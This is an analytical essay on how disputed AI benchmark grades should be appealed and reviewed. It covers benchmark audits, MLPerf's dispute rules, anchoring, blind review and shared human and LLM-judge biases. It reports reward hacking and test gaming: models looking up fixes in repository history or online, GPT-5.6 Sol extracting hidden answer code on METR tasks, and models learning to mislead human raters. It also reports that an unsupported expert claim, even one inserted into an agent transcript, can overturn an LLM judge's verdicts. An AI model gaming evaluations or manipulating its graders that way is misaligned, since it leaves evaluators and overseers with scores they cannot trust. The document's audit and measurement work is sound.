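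Datacurve, which sells a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, has also audited SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had an LLM judge decide whether the solutions worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions the judge marked correct and accepted 8.5% of those it marked wrong, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's tests.

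Those rates cannot hold for every model. If the tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, even a perfect model would score only 76%, but OpenAI reports that a frontier model scored 80.3%. The 30 tasks may have been unusually faulty, or the best models may have submitted code close to the original fix, which the tests accept. The LLM judge may also have been wrong, and the 900 runs on each benchmark are weak evidence about the hundreds of tasks that Datacurve did not sample.

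Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, challenged SWE-bench Pro scores. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Cursor used an AI agent to read the run records and concluded that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful runs, either in the project's version history or on the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by a similar amount.

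A model that passes a task illegitimately may still be able to solve it. The looked-up fixes account for about 55 points of Opus's original score (63% of 87.1), but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. If a rival asked for every such pass to become a fail, the resulting score would understate what the model can do.

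### Private problems and wrong answer keys

Outsiders can challenge only the problems and answers they can see. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath benchmark. Withholding the rest helps keep them out of training data. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the unpublished problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that, before the correction, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. OpenAI was therefore the only developer that could check those 28 answers for errors and appeal.

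Errors can go unreported even in public problems. In a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader pointed out that the first public example problem made no sense as stated, and that apparently nobody had reported it. The problem's author confirmed that one formula was wrong, and Epoch AI's website now has a corrected version.

Epoch AI had also found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and it corrected the scores of all five model configurations that deserved credit. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a systematic AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would wait for a human review. The version released in June corrected or removed 42% of the problems, including 19 of the original 50 in Tier 4. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in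 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's summary, scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

FutureHouse and Scale AI reached different error rates in their dispute over Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse noticed errors in the answer key while testing its agent on chemistry and biology questions. It investigated and found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) adds that the research supported about half of the answers, while about a fifth depended on interpretation. Scale AI's own check of a health-focused subset found an error rate of 18%, or 25% when disagreement between experts was counted differently.

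How the makers chose questions helps explain even the lower figure. They wanted questions that frontier models failed, but a model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the key is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models can answer 80% of the other 950. A filter that keeps only apparent failures will keep all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Human review did not make up for this. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

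### A procedure that makes rivals review each other

A commenter on the post about SWE-bench Pro had audited the whole benchmark and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. They reported this in the project's repository but got no reply. Appeals can easily go unanswered when nobody is responsible for answering them.

MLPerf, a group of benchmarks run by the industry association MLCommons, has detailed rules for disputes. It measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, so its disputes concern code and configuration, not the quality of answers. Under a 2024 version of the rules, every company that submits results must review at least one other company's submission. The organisers rank companies by number of results and pair those next to each other in the ranking, so large submitters tend to review each other.

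Reviewers can see all the results and code before publication. An objection has to cite the offending lines and the rule they violate, which discourages vague complaints. The submitter then responds. If both sides agree there is a problem, the submitter fixes it; otherwise, a committee decides. The example schedule allows one week for filing objections, one for deciding them and one for corrections.

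Each submitting company has a representative on the committee. If the committee cannot reach a consensus, each submitter has one vote, even on its own case. The rules call this a "balance of interests" and a practical way to handle having competitors on the committee. Non-submitters vote only to break a tie, and if none of them can or will vote, a random number generator decides.

After publication, any MLCommons member can object, but only if the results broke the rules and fixing the problem would lower performance by more than 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they accept it, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a brief confidential report that includes the submitter's response.

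This procedure gives rivals the motive and the evidence to challenge a false pass. An equivalent for AI models would have to let competing developers read each other's outputs, which might reveal more than they would accept. The procedure also gives submitters no reason to object to a fault that benefits them all equally. Customers might object, but they have no say before publication, and the committee's deliberations are confidential.

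### What to change after a successful appeal

Changing only the contested score takes the least work and may be enough if the grader misread a single output. If a test or answer key is wrong, every system that attempted the task needs rescoring. For this reason, Epoch AI credited all five configurations affected by the two faulty problems.

*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (Mikhelson, 2026) applies this principle to an exam for university students, not AI systems. Students talk to an AI examiner and can object if a question rests on a false premise. If the instructor agrees, the system excludes the question for every student who received it, including those who did not object. When an instructor changes a score, the grader uses the change as an example and marks the whole class again. An instructor's mistake would therefore affect the whole class too.

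A developer can regrade stored outputs if only the answer key was wrong, but if the wording of the task was wrong, models have to attempt a corrected version. Older models' scores can't be compared with scores on the new version until those models are retested. Epoch AI gave the corrected FrontierMath a new version number and retested a selection of notable models.

Removing faulty tasks avoids writing new ones but can introduce another bias. If a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, including 20 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, removing those 82 would raise its score from 80% to 90.9% (380 of 418). Any false passes among the remaining tasks would still count, because the audit did not check those tasks for them. Auditors would therefore also have to check a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

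If too many tasks are faulty, the last resort is to stop using the benchmark. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis did so before OpenAI published its audit. Withdrawal ends the series of comparable scores, and the replacement may be no better. For example, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within five months.

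### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

One decision about disputed passes can change a result more than years of progress normally would. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task prohibits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

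| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

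METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it did not do, while counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval becomes so wide.

OpenAI would have an obvious reason to contest the standard rule, and a rival would have one to defend it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement, a formal role that rivals normally lack. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to this review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

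METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. No ruling on the recorded runs could establish whether the model would have solved those tasks honestly. That would take new runs with the loopholes closed, and perhaps clearer instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

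## Who decides an appeal and what the reviewer is shown

An appeal corrects a score only if the person or model deciding it can detect what the first grader missed. A reviewer who has already read the automated grade may repeat it, and one who has read only the complaint may defer to it.

### The possible deciders

A developer can send an appeal to the same automated grader, another model, the rubric's author, one independent person or a panel.

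| Decider | Independence from the first score | Expertise | Cost | Power to change scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grader | None | Same as before | Lowest | One score |
| Another model | Partial, since models share errors | Often enough to check an exact answer | Low | One score |
| Rubric's author | Low, because the author may defend the wording | Best knowledge of what the task was meant to test | One person's time for every appeal | The rubric, and so every score based on it |
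| One independent person | High | Varies with the person | Up to an hour per case | One score, plus a recommendation on the rubric |
| Panel | High if members judge separately | Broadest | Multiplied by the number of members | Whatever the benchmark's rules allow |

The last column gives a sensible division of authority, but it can vary. Nobody on the list is best in every respect. For example, the person who knows the most about the task also has the most reason to defend it.

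### Student appeals that LLMs decided

The evidence on appeals to the same kind of grader comes from student exams, not AI systems. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes AI-PAT, an LLM-based tool that marked about 850 exam papers in a programming course at a Turkish university. Students could object to a grade through an online form. An LLM then received the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the objection, and ruled on the appeal.

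The grade changed in 137 of 185 appeals (74%). The average grade across all 185 rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100. Quiz grades rose most, by 14.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the midterm and 7.5 for the final exam. Quizzes usually had a single question, so one changed judgement could change the whole grade.

A reversal rate of 74% could mean that the first grades were poor or that the model gave way to the students. If *j* is the share of appeals that are justified, *g* the share of justified appeals that succeed and *w* the share of unjustified ones that succeed, then

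reversal rate = j × g + (1 − j) × w

A perfect decider would grant 74% of appeals if 74% were justified. If only 40% were justified, a decider that granted all of those and 57% of the others would also grant 74%. Students object when a grade looks too low, so the appeals include many cases in which random variation lowered the grade, and running the grader again would raise their average.

Aytutuldu and colleagues report no human regrading of the appealed answers, so we can't tell how many of the changes were right. Their other results suggest that many grades were open to argument. On 73 final exams, Gemini 2.0 Pro gave an average of 43.6 points and GPT-4o gave 36.1, a gap as large as the average gain from appealing a final exam grade. Two people who marked the same 30 answers to one question gave averages of 6.8 and 9.0 out of 15, a difference of about 15 percentage points, so regrading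 by one person would not have settled which changes were right.

Of the 49 students who answered a survey at the end of the course, 43 opposed further use of the tool and none expressed confidence in its fairness. Aytutuldu and colleagues conclude that such a tool needs human oversight.

A deciding model that grants even a small share of unjustified appeals can add more errors than it corrects. In the running example of 10,000 outputs, the judge fails 5,000, of which 200 are false fails. Suppose the developer appeals all 5,000, and the model grants every justified appeal and 10% of the others. It corrects 200 scores and creates 480 new false passes. The pass rate rises from 50% to 56.8%, although the true rate is 47.1%. The model would have to grant no more than 4.2% of the unjustified appeals to avoid a net increase in errors.

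A developer can measure *w* directly by attaching invented objections to outputs that people have confirmed as failures and counting how many scores the model changes. Running the same outputs again without objections would show how many of those changes come from chance.

### What a claim does to a second model

An appeal could go to a stronger model that can check the facts for itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an AI agent had worked on. Each judge graded a case three times, and its majority verdict counted. It then graded the case three more times with an added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

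The claim came with no evidence, yet it led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. All four judges (two Claude models and two open-weight models) changed some correct verdicts on each of the five sets of tasks. A few of these changes would probably have occurred on a second attempt even without the claim, though taking the majority of three runs limits this.

In one case, where the agent had to migrate a database, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But with the false note in its prompt, it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the work. Brown and colleagues use the term over-trust for cases where the judge investigates, states the correct conclusion and then accepts the false claim anyway. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful changes by one Claude judge and 75% by the other.

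For these two judges, longer investigations were associated with more overturned verdicts. The extra work did not necessarily cause the errors, because harder cases may both take longer and be easier to overturn. But the result gives developers little reason to hope that more tools or effort will protect an appeal from a confident false claim.

Brown and colleagues then varied the wording of the notes. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the errors in failed work and counted how many more types of error it reported after reading each note. Stating that an error was present raised the count much more than telling the model to check for it, and "definitely" raised it more than "might". Claims attributed to an expert had the largest effect and claims attributed to an earlier LLM judge had the smallest, though it was still substantial. A note that named a source but gave no verdict had about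 the same effect as filler text.

Given these results, a developer passing on an appeal can leave the verdict open by writing "check whether the instructions allow this answer" rather than "the test is wrong," which invites agreement. The note still had about half its usual effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's transcript, so an agent could influence the decider that way without filing an appeal.

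Most appeals by developers claim that failed work is good. False claims of success overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure on four of the five sets of tasks, but more on SWE-bench Verified. An agent or developer arguing its own case may also be less persuasive than the supposed expert in the experiment, but the experiment did not test this. Simple safeguards reduced the number of harmful changes but never eliminated them, and they prevented some changes that would have corrected a wrong verdict.

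Withholding the first verdict removes the claim altogether. In the cascade described earlier, for example, GPT-6 never saw JEV's verdict. Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, used a similar arrangement to repair doubtful grades. They were studying how a chat assistant should retrieve old conversations, and the answering model, Qwen3-14B, had graded its own answers. Four replies were recorded as correct even though they openly gave no answer.

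OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra regraded all 877 distinct cases under the same rubrics. A second model then ruled on 26 selected cases without access to the original grades. The process changed 94 grades, 84 of them from incorrect to correct. Two people later checked a random sample and agreed with the new grades on 92 of 99 cases. Another model can therefore decide appeals well when it is given the answer, the reference and the rubric, but not anyone else's conclusions.

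### Which person decides

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) studied release checks for a marketing chatbot. Two evaluators and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted or rejected the same 60 replies without seeing the results of the automated checks.

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and first evaluator | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Judge and second evaluator | 73.3% | 0.149 |
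| First and second evaluator | 83.3% | 0.359 |

The first evaluator's kappa was higher with the judge than with the second evaluator. A developer who had hired only one evaluator would have found the judge moderately reliable if they had hired the first, but barely better than chance if they had hired the second.

The published figures imply that the judge rejected 16 replies, the first evaluator 12 and the second 6. If the chatbot's developer had appealed all 16 of the judge's rejections, the first evaluator would have reversed 8 of them and the second 13. Requiring both to agree before reversing a score would have produced between 6 and 8 reversals. The sample is small, but the success rate of the same appeals would have been 50% or 81%, depending on which evaluator reviewed them.

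A panel reduces this element of luck. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that another professor would give the same grades. For the average of all 17, reliability was 0.96. If the graders' individual errors are independent, the reliability of an average of *k* graders is

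k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where *r* is the reliability of one grader. With an *r* of 0.58, two graders reach 0.73, three reach 0.81 and five reach 0.87. For 17, the formula gives the 0.96 that the study found. The second reviewer adds 0.15 and the third only 0.07, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to have two people decide twice as many cases than to have four decide each one.

Clearer marking criteria can also reduce disagreement between reviewers. On a German mock exam that Nagl cites, correctors' grades spread over 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 with one. Different groups marked with and without the scheme, so it may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer whose reviewers keep disagreeing should check the rubric before adding more reviewers.

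A panel of models is a weaker substitute for a panel of people because models share errors and can all miss a defensible reading that some people would adopt. In a study of Thai bar exam essays, three examiners disagreed on a point that the grading rules did not settle. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's equally defensible one. An appeal that rests on an unusual but sound reading of a task would probably fail before a panel of models.

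A reviewer's expertise matters most when someone challenges a false pass. Nagl describes a Polish exam for the public-procurement appeals board. An LLM judge that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given the same three 8 to 37 points and failed them for fundamental errors. If an outside auditor had contested the LLM judge's passes and a similar LLM judge had decided the appeal, the auditor would probably have lost.

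### Disputes that belong to the rubric's author

Some appeals depend on what the rubric means, which an independent reviewer has no authority to settle. In the human check by Knight and colleagues, for example, people disagreed with the automated grade in seven cases from the random sample, and five of those concerned a single question. The chat assistant had said that it found nothing relevant in the old conversations, then gave some generic tips that included the correct answer.

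The automated grader passed all five answers because the reference answer was there. The two people rejected them because the assistant showed little sign of having recovered the information. Both sides read the answers correctly but disagreed on whether to give credit under the rubric for a correct statement or for evidence of memory. One ruling by the rubric's author would decide all five cases. If the author sided with the automated grader, its agreement with people would rise from 92 to 97 of 99.

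A task's author should rule on such a question in general terms, without knowing which system gains, because otherwise the ruling may depend on who appealed. The author is a poor choice for deciding whether the task itself is faulty, since that would mean admitting a mistake. In the benchmark disputes in the previous section, outsiders and companies whose systems were graded found many faults that the benchmark makers had missed.

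### Anchoring and blind review

Anchoring is the tendency of a reviewer who has seen an earlier verdict to move towards it. Nagl cites studies of exam marking in which second markers moved towards a grade they had already seen. In an appeal, a reviewer who has seen the first grade may therefore uphold it when it is wrong, even if they would not have given it themselves. Agreement between the reviewer and the first grader also no longer shows that the two reached the same conclusion independently.

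The usual way to stop an earlier verdict from influencing the reviewer is blind review, in which the reviewer grades the case without seeing that verdict. The person who checked disputed labels in the JEV study worked this way. Blind reviewers may still share some of the automated grader's biases.

Knight and colleagues combined 100 randomly chosen cases with 25 others they particularly wanted to check, and shuffled them. Two graders each saw the question, the reference answer, the response and the rubric, but not the automated grade or the reason for including the case. They gave different first grades on 22 cases and settled these by discussion, still without seeing the automated grade.

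The discussion did not bring the human graders closer to the automated grader. On the random sample, the first human grader had agreed with it on 91 of 98 cases, and the grades settled in discussion agreed with it on 92 of 99. Neither human grader knew the automated verdicts, so this agreement is evidence about the automated grader's accuracy.

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mark the midterm papers of 60 students in a computer graphics course. AlGhamdi, who taught the course and wrote the exam, had already marked 35 of the papers without seeing Claude Code's grades. He then compared the two sets of grades and re-examined every item on which they differed by at least half a mark, so this second review was not blind.

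In the 20 papers used to measure agreement, 116 of the 440 item grades differed by that much. AlGhamdi raised eight of his own grades to match the AI's and revised three more for reasons unrelated to the AI's grade. He overruled seven AI grades, for example where an answer contained the right keywords but showed no understanding. In one other case, he confirmed his own grade, which was lower than the AI's. He left the other disagreements as they were.

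This is a reasonable way to arrive at fair grades for students, since the comparison exposed mistakes by both graders that neither would have found alone. But it has a serious weakness as a measurement, because AlGhamdi calculated every agreement figure from the revised grades. The reported correlation is 0.97, and the AI's marks were on average 0.68 higher out of 20. However, 15 of the changes replaced one grader's mark after comparison with the other's. If each of those changes closed a gap of just half a mark where the AI had marked higher, the AI's marks before the review were on average just over one mark higher.

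The review also made no changes to the other 15 blind-marked papers, although the same rate would have produced about 14. It may have been less thorough for those papers. Since AlGhamdi re-examined only disagreements, any error that both he and the AI made stayed in the grades.

The eight grades AlGhamdi raised could be corrections of his own slips or cases of anchoring. His design cannot separate the two, because he had no comparison group that re-examined the same items without the AI's grades. Every student also had an unconditional right to a full manual regrading, but AlGhamdi would have decided the appeal himself after reading the AI's report on the paper, so it would not have been blind.

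Separating anchoring from correction takes a controlled experiment. A developer could take cases with a known correct grade, attach wrong automated grades to them and show those grades to a random half of the reviewers. The difference in error rates between the two halves would measure how strongly the wrong grades anchor reviewers. About 200 reviews in each half would usually be enough to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 20%. Nagl lists it as untested in legal grading whether examiners correct a model's confident but wrong proposal.

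### What examination law requires

Courts have dealt with contested grades for longer than AI developers have, though their rules protect people and do not apply to AI systems. In Germany, when a candidate makes substantiated objections to an exam grade, the original examiners must reconsider it themselves and may not leave this to another body. Explaining the first grade in writing does not count as reconsidering it.

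This puts expertise and consistency ahead of independence. Each examiner may set their own standard for a task but must apply it equally to every script. An outside reviewer with a more lenient standard would apply that standard only to the candidates who appealed. The same problem arises in AI evaluation. Maiorano's first evaluator accepted 48 of the 60 replies and the second accepted 54, so a developer whose appeal went to the second would gain an advantage over competitors that did not appeal.

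In Germany, independent review of an exam grade comes at a later stage, in court. Judges check in full whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but they leave finer judgements, such as how persuasive an answer is, mostly to the examiner. A benchmark could similarly have independent reviewers decide whether an answer is acceptable and let the original grading process decide how many points an acceptable answer earns.

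According to Nagl, German federal constitutional law allows a second examiner to see the first grade, provided they read the script and evaluate it independently. Nagl still recommends that examiners form a view before they see a model's grade, as a matter of good method rather than legal duty.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with limited exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a score can itself be such a decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. A grade may therefore still count as solely automated if an examiner simply adopts the one a model gave. Human involvement has to be meaningful, but what counts as meaningful in practice is unsettled.

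The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. From December 2027, it will require institutions that use them to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene. AI-PAT's appeal process had no such person. No law requires one for an evaluation of AI systems, but it is still useful to ask whether any human reviewer examined the case themselves and could have changed the result.

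### A review procedure

The following procedure combines the parts that the evidence supports. The example is the faulty programming problem described earlier, in which A³ must be the lowest power of A that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M. The test accepts only (2, 7), so an agent that answers (4, 9) fails, and its developer appeals.

1. A coordinator who will not decide the case asks the developer which requirement is in dispute and what the evidence is. The coordinator then turns the complaint into a neutral question: does (4, 9) meet every condition in the instructions? Brown and colleagues found that a request to check moves a judge far less than an assertion does.

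2. The coordinator removes the automated grade, its reasoning and the name of the system, and mixes the case with uncontested ones. Reviewers then cannot infer from the file that somebody has complained. The shuffled packet that Knight and colleagues used served the same purpose.

3. Two people with the relevant expertise grade the case separately and record their grades. Here both can work out that 4 and 16 leave remainders of 4 and 7 when divided by 9, while 64 leaves 1, so the answer is valid. Maiorano's results show the risk of relying on one person when the answer is less clear-cut.

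4. If the two disagree, they discuss the case, still without the automated grade. If they find that they read the rubric differently, they stop and send the question to its author, without saying which system is involved.

5. The coordinator now reveals the automated grade, its reasons and the full appeal. The reviewers may change their grade but must explain why, and the record keeps both versions. This step can catch human slips. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest gaps between professors' and a model's grades on US law exams, they found errors by the professor as well as the model. Keeping the first version avoids the problem in AlGhamdi's figures, because the developer can still calculate agreement from the blind grades.

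6. The reviewers classify the ruling as a grading slip, a fault in the rubric or task, or an individual exception, a division that Nagl recommends for the grading record. In the example, the fault lies in the test. Its author changes it to accept any valid pair, and the developer rescores every system that attempted the problem.

7. Throughout, the coordinator includes control cases whose correct grades are already known. Some carry invented appeals, and others carry wrong automated grades that the reviewers see in step 5. The share of these that the reviewers get wrong shows how far they give way to complaints and to the automated grader.

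At 15 minutes per review, two people would need 125 hours in total to each review 200 appeals and 50 control cases. With 1,000 appeals, of which 200 are justified, two reviews of each would take 500 hours. Using the second reviewer only when the first would change the score would take about 300 hours if the first reviewer made no mistakes, but a justified appeal that the first reviewer wrongly rejected would not get a second review. The second reviewer should also receive some cases in which the first left the score unchanged, because otherwise the second reviewer could infer the first's verdict from the referral.

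## Biases that human reviewers share with automated graders

Hiding the automated grade from reviewers prevents anchoring, but it does not help if reviewers independently make the same mistakes as the grader. An LLM judge may pass a long, well-organised answer with a false claim in the middle, and so may a reviewer who never saw the judge's verdict.

If *e* is the grader's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors that the reviewer also misses, then

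errors left after review = e × m

If an automated grader is wrong on 10% of outputs, a reviewer who misses 10% of those errors leaves 1% of outputs wrongly graded. If the same features mislead both the grader and the reviewer, the reviewer might miss half of the errors and leave 5% of outputs wrongly graded.

A reviewer's overall accuracy does not show how many of the grader's mistakes the reviewer shares. Suppose a grader misjudges 100 of 1,000 outputs, and two reviewers also misjudge 100 each. The first reviewer shares 10 of the grader's mistakes and the second shares 50. Both reviewers are 90% accurate, and the second agrees with the grader more often (90% against 82%). But even if someone correctly settles every disagreement between reviewer and grader, 50 errors remain with the second reviewer, compared with 10 with the first.

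Audits also undercount a grader's errors when human reviewers make the same mistakes. If reviewers missed as many of the LongDS-Bench judge's false passes as they found, nearly one in five of the answers it passed was wrong, rather than one in ten.

### How graders acquire human biases

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers in which people chose the one they preferred. The model learns whatever predicts those choices, including features that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 such pairs from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

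Developers may also adjust an LLM judge until its verdicts match human labels, and they usually report that match as proof of the judge's quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), for example, reviews research reporting that step-by-step reasoning raises the correlation between judges' scores and human scores. If the human labels contain a bias, a judge that shares it will match them more closely than one that does not.

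A programming experiment shows how this can favour the worse grader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used an automated stand-in for human reviewers. Reviewers in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the stand-in accepted any program that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests for that problem. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem.

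The stand-in grader, which ran two easy tests, gave verdicts that had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The full suite, which defined whether a program was correct, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts. A developer who chose the grader that agreed more with people would have picked the stand-in over the full suite.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

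*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Chen and colleagues, was an early study of judgement bias in both humans and LLMs. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of biases in LLM judges, lists three that it traces to work from that period: overlooking fallacies, deferring to authority and favouring attractive presentation. Later studies measured such effects by giving people and models the same answers to judge.

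Bharadwaj and colleagues compared human and automated preferences for five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote them again to produce a plain version for comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted. Four reward models and three LLM judges, all now several generations old, chose between the same pairs.

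People and reward models had nearly the same preference for lists. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. The preference is not always a mistake, since a list may be easier to read. But when a list hides a weak argument, a human reviewer is unlikely to correct the reward model.

Choosing flattering answers at similar average rates is not enough to establish that people and automated graders share a bias. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and reward models did so slightly less often. But they disagreed on 40.6% of the individual pairs, only somewhat less than the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen independently at those rates. The LLM judges chose the flattering answer much more often, in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

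Reward models disagreed with the human majority on vagueness and jargon more than half the time, because they favoured both much more than people did. Human review is therefore a better check on a grader that rewards vague or needlessly technical answers than on one that rewards lists.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models to rely less on each feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but for lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. They attribute the rise to overcorrection, since the models had preferred lists no more than people did. But if the human preference for lists is itself a bias, the retrained models may judge lists better even though they disagree with people more often.

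### Length and citations

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared people and LLM judges on longer scientific answers. Its main data were 12,249 choices that 102 researchers had made between pairs of answers with citations. Four open-weight judges then chose between the same answers. The study estimated the effect of each feature of the answers while holding the others constant.

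One feature was the diversity of the citations, measured as

diversity = −Σ over sources of p × log₂ p

where *p* is the share of the answer's citations that go to a source. Ten citations to ten different papers score 3.32. If nine of the ten go to one paper, the score is 0.47.

The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed when its advantage on a feature rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

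| | Diversity of citations | Number of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 points | −3.5 points |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | No significant effect |
| Qwen | +6.2 | No significant effect |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 |

Researchers and automated judges both favoured diverse citations, but the judges' preference was about three to four times as strong. The researchers could open the cited papers, while the judges had only the answer's text and their existing knowledge of the literature. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

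Answer length had no significant effect on the researchers' choices, but Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers. Researchers reviewing those two judges would probably notice answers that won on length alone.

Some human reviewers favor answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users voted on answers from AI systems that search the web, citations that supported a claim raised an answer's appeal by 0.29 on the study's scale. Irrelevant citations raised it by 0.27, and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) found that when one literature review had many more citations than the other, the number of citations nearly determined the vote.

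These results differ from the researchers' preference for fewer citations, partly because Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity and from the answer's length and content. An answer with many citations is often also longer, with more varied sources and more content. But professional experience does not seem to protect reviewers completely. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who, over three rounds, kept treating dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible. The evaluators also merged their separate criteria into a few overall impressions, so a detailed rubric does not guarantee that a person checks each item.

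### Confident tone, source labels and missed errors

The evidence that a confident tone sways both people and LLM judges is less direct. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers sound assertive. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, expert notes had more effect on LLM judges when they said "definitely" than when they said "might". But those notes were not part of the graded answers, so the two results do not show that the same confident answers mislead both people and LLM judges.

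People can be more biased than LLM judges when they know who wrote a text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three LLMs rated the logic of comments on news headlines, some of which were labelled as written by a human or an AI. The labels biased people's judgements of fallacies more than the models'. Removing the system's name from a case therefore protects human reviewers as well as LLM judges from this bias.

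Polished writing can hide factual errors from both human reviewers and automated graders, at least at first. In the Polish appeals-board exam described earlier, an LLM judge gave high marks to AI-written judgments that the official committee failed. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), the committee also had the initial impression that the judgments were legally valid. On closer examination, it found that some of the judgments cited laws that did not exist or applied real laws to irrelevant points. All the models received zero points for legal provisions, though they did exceptionally well on style and language.

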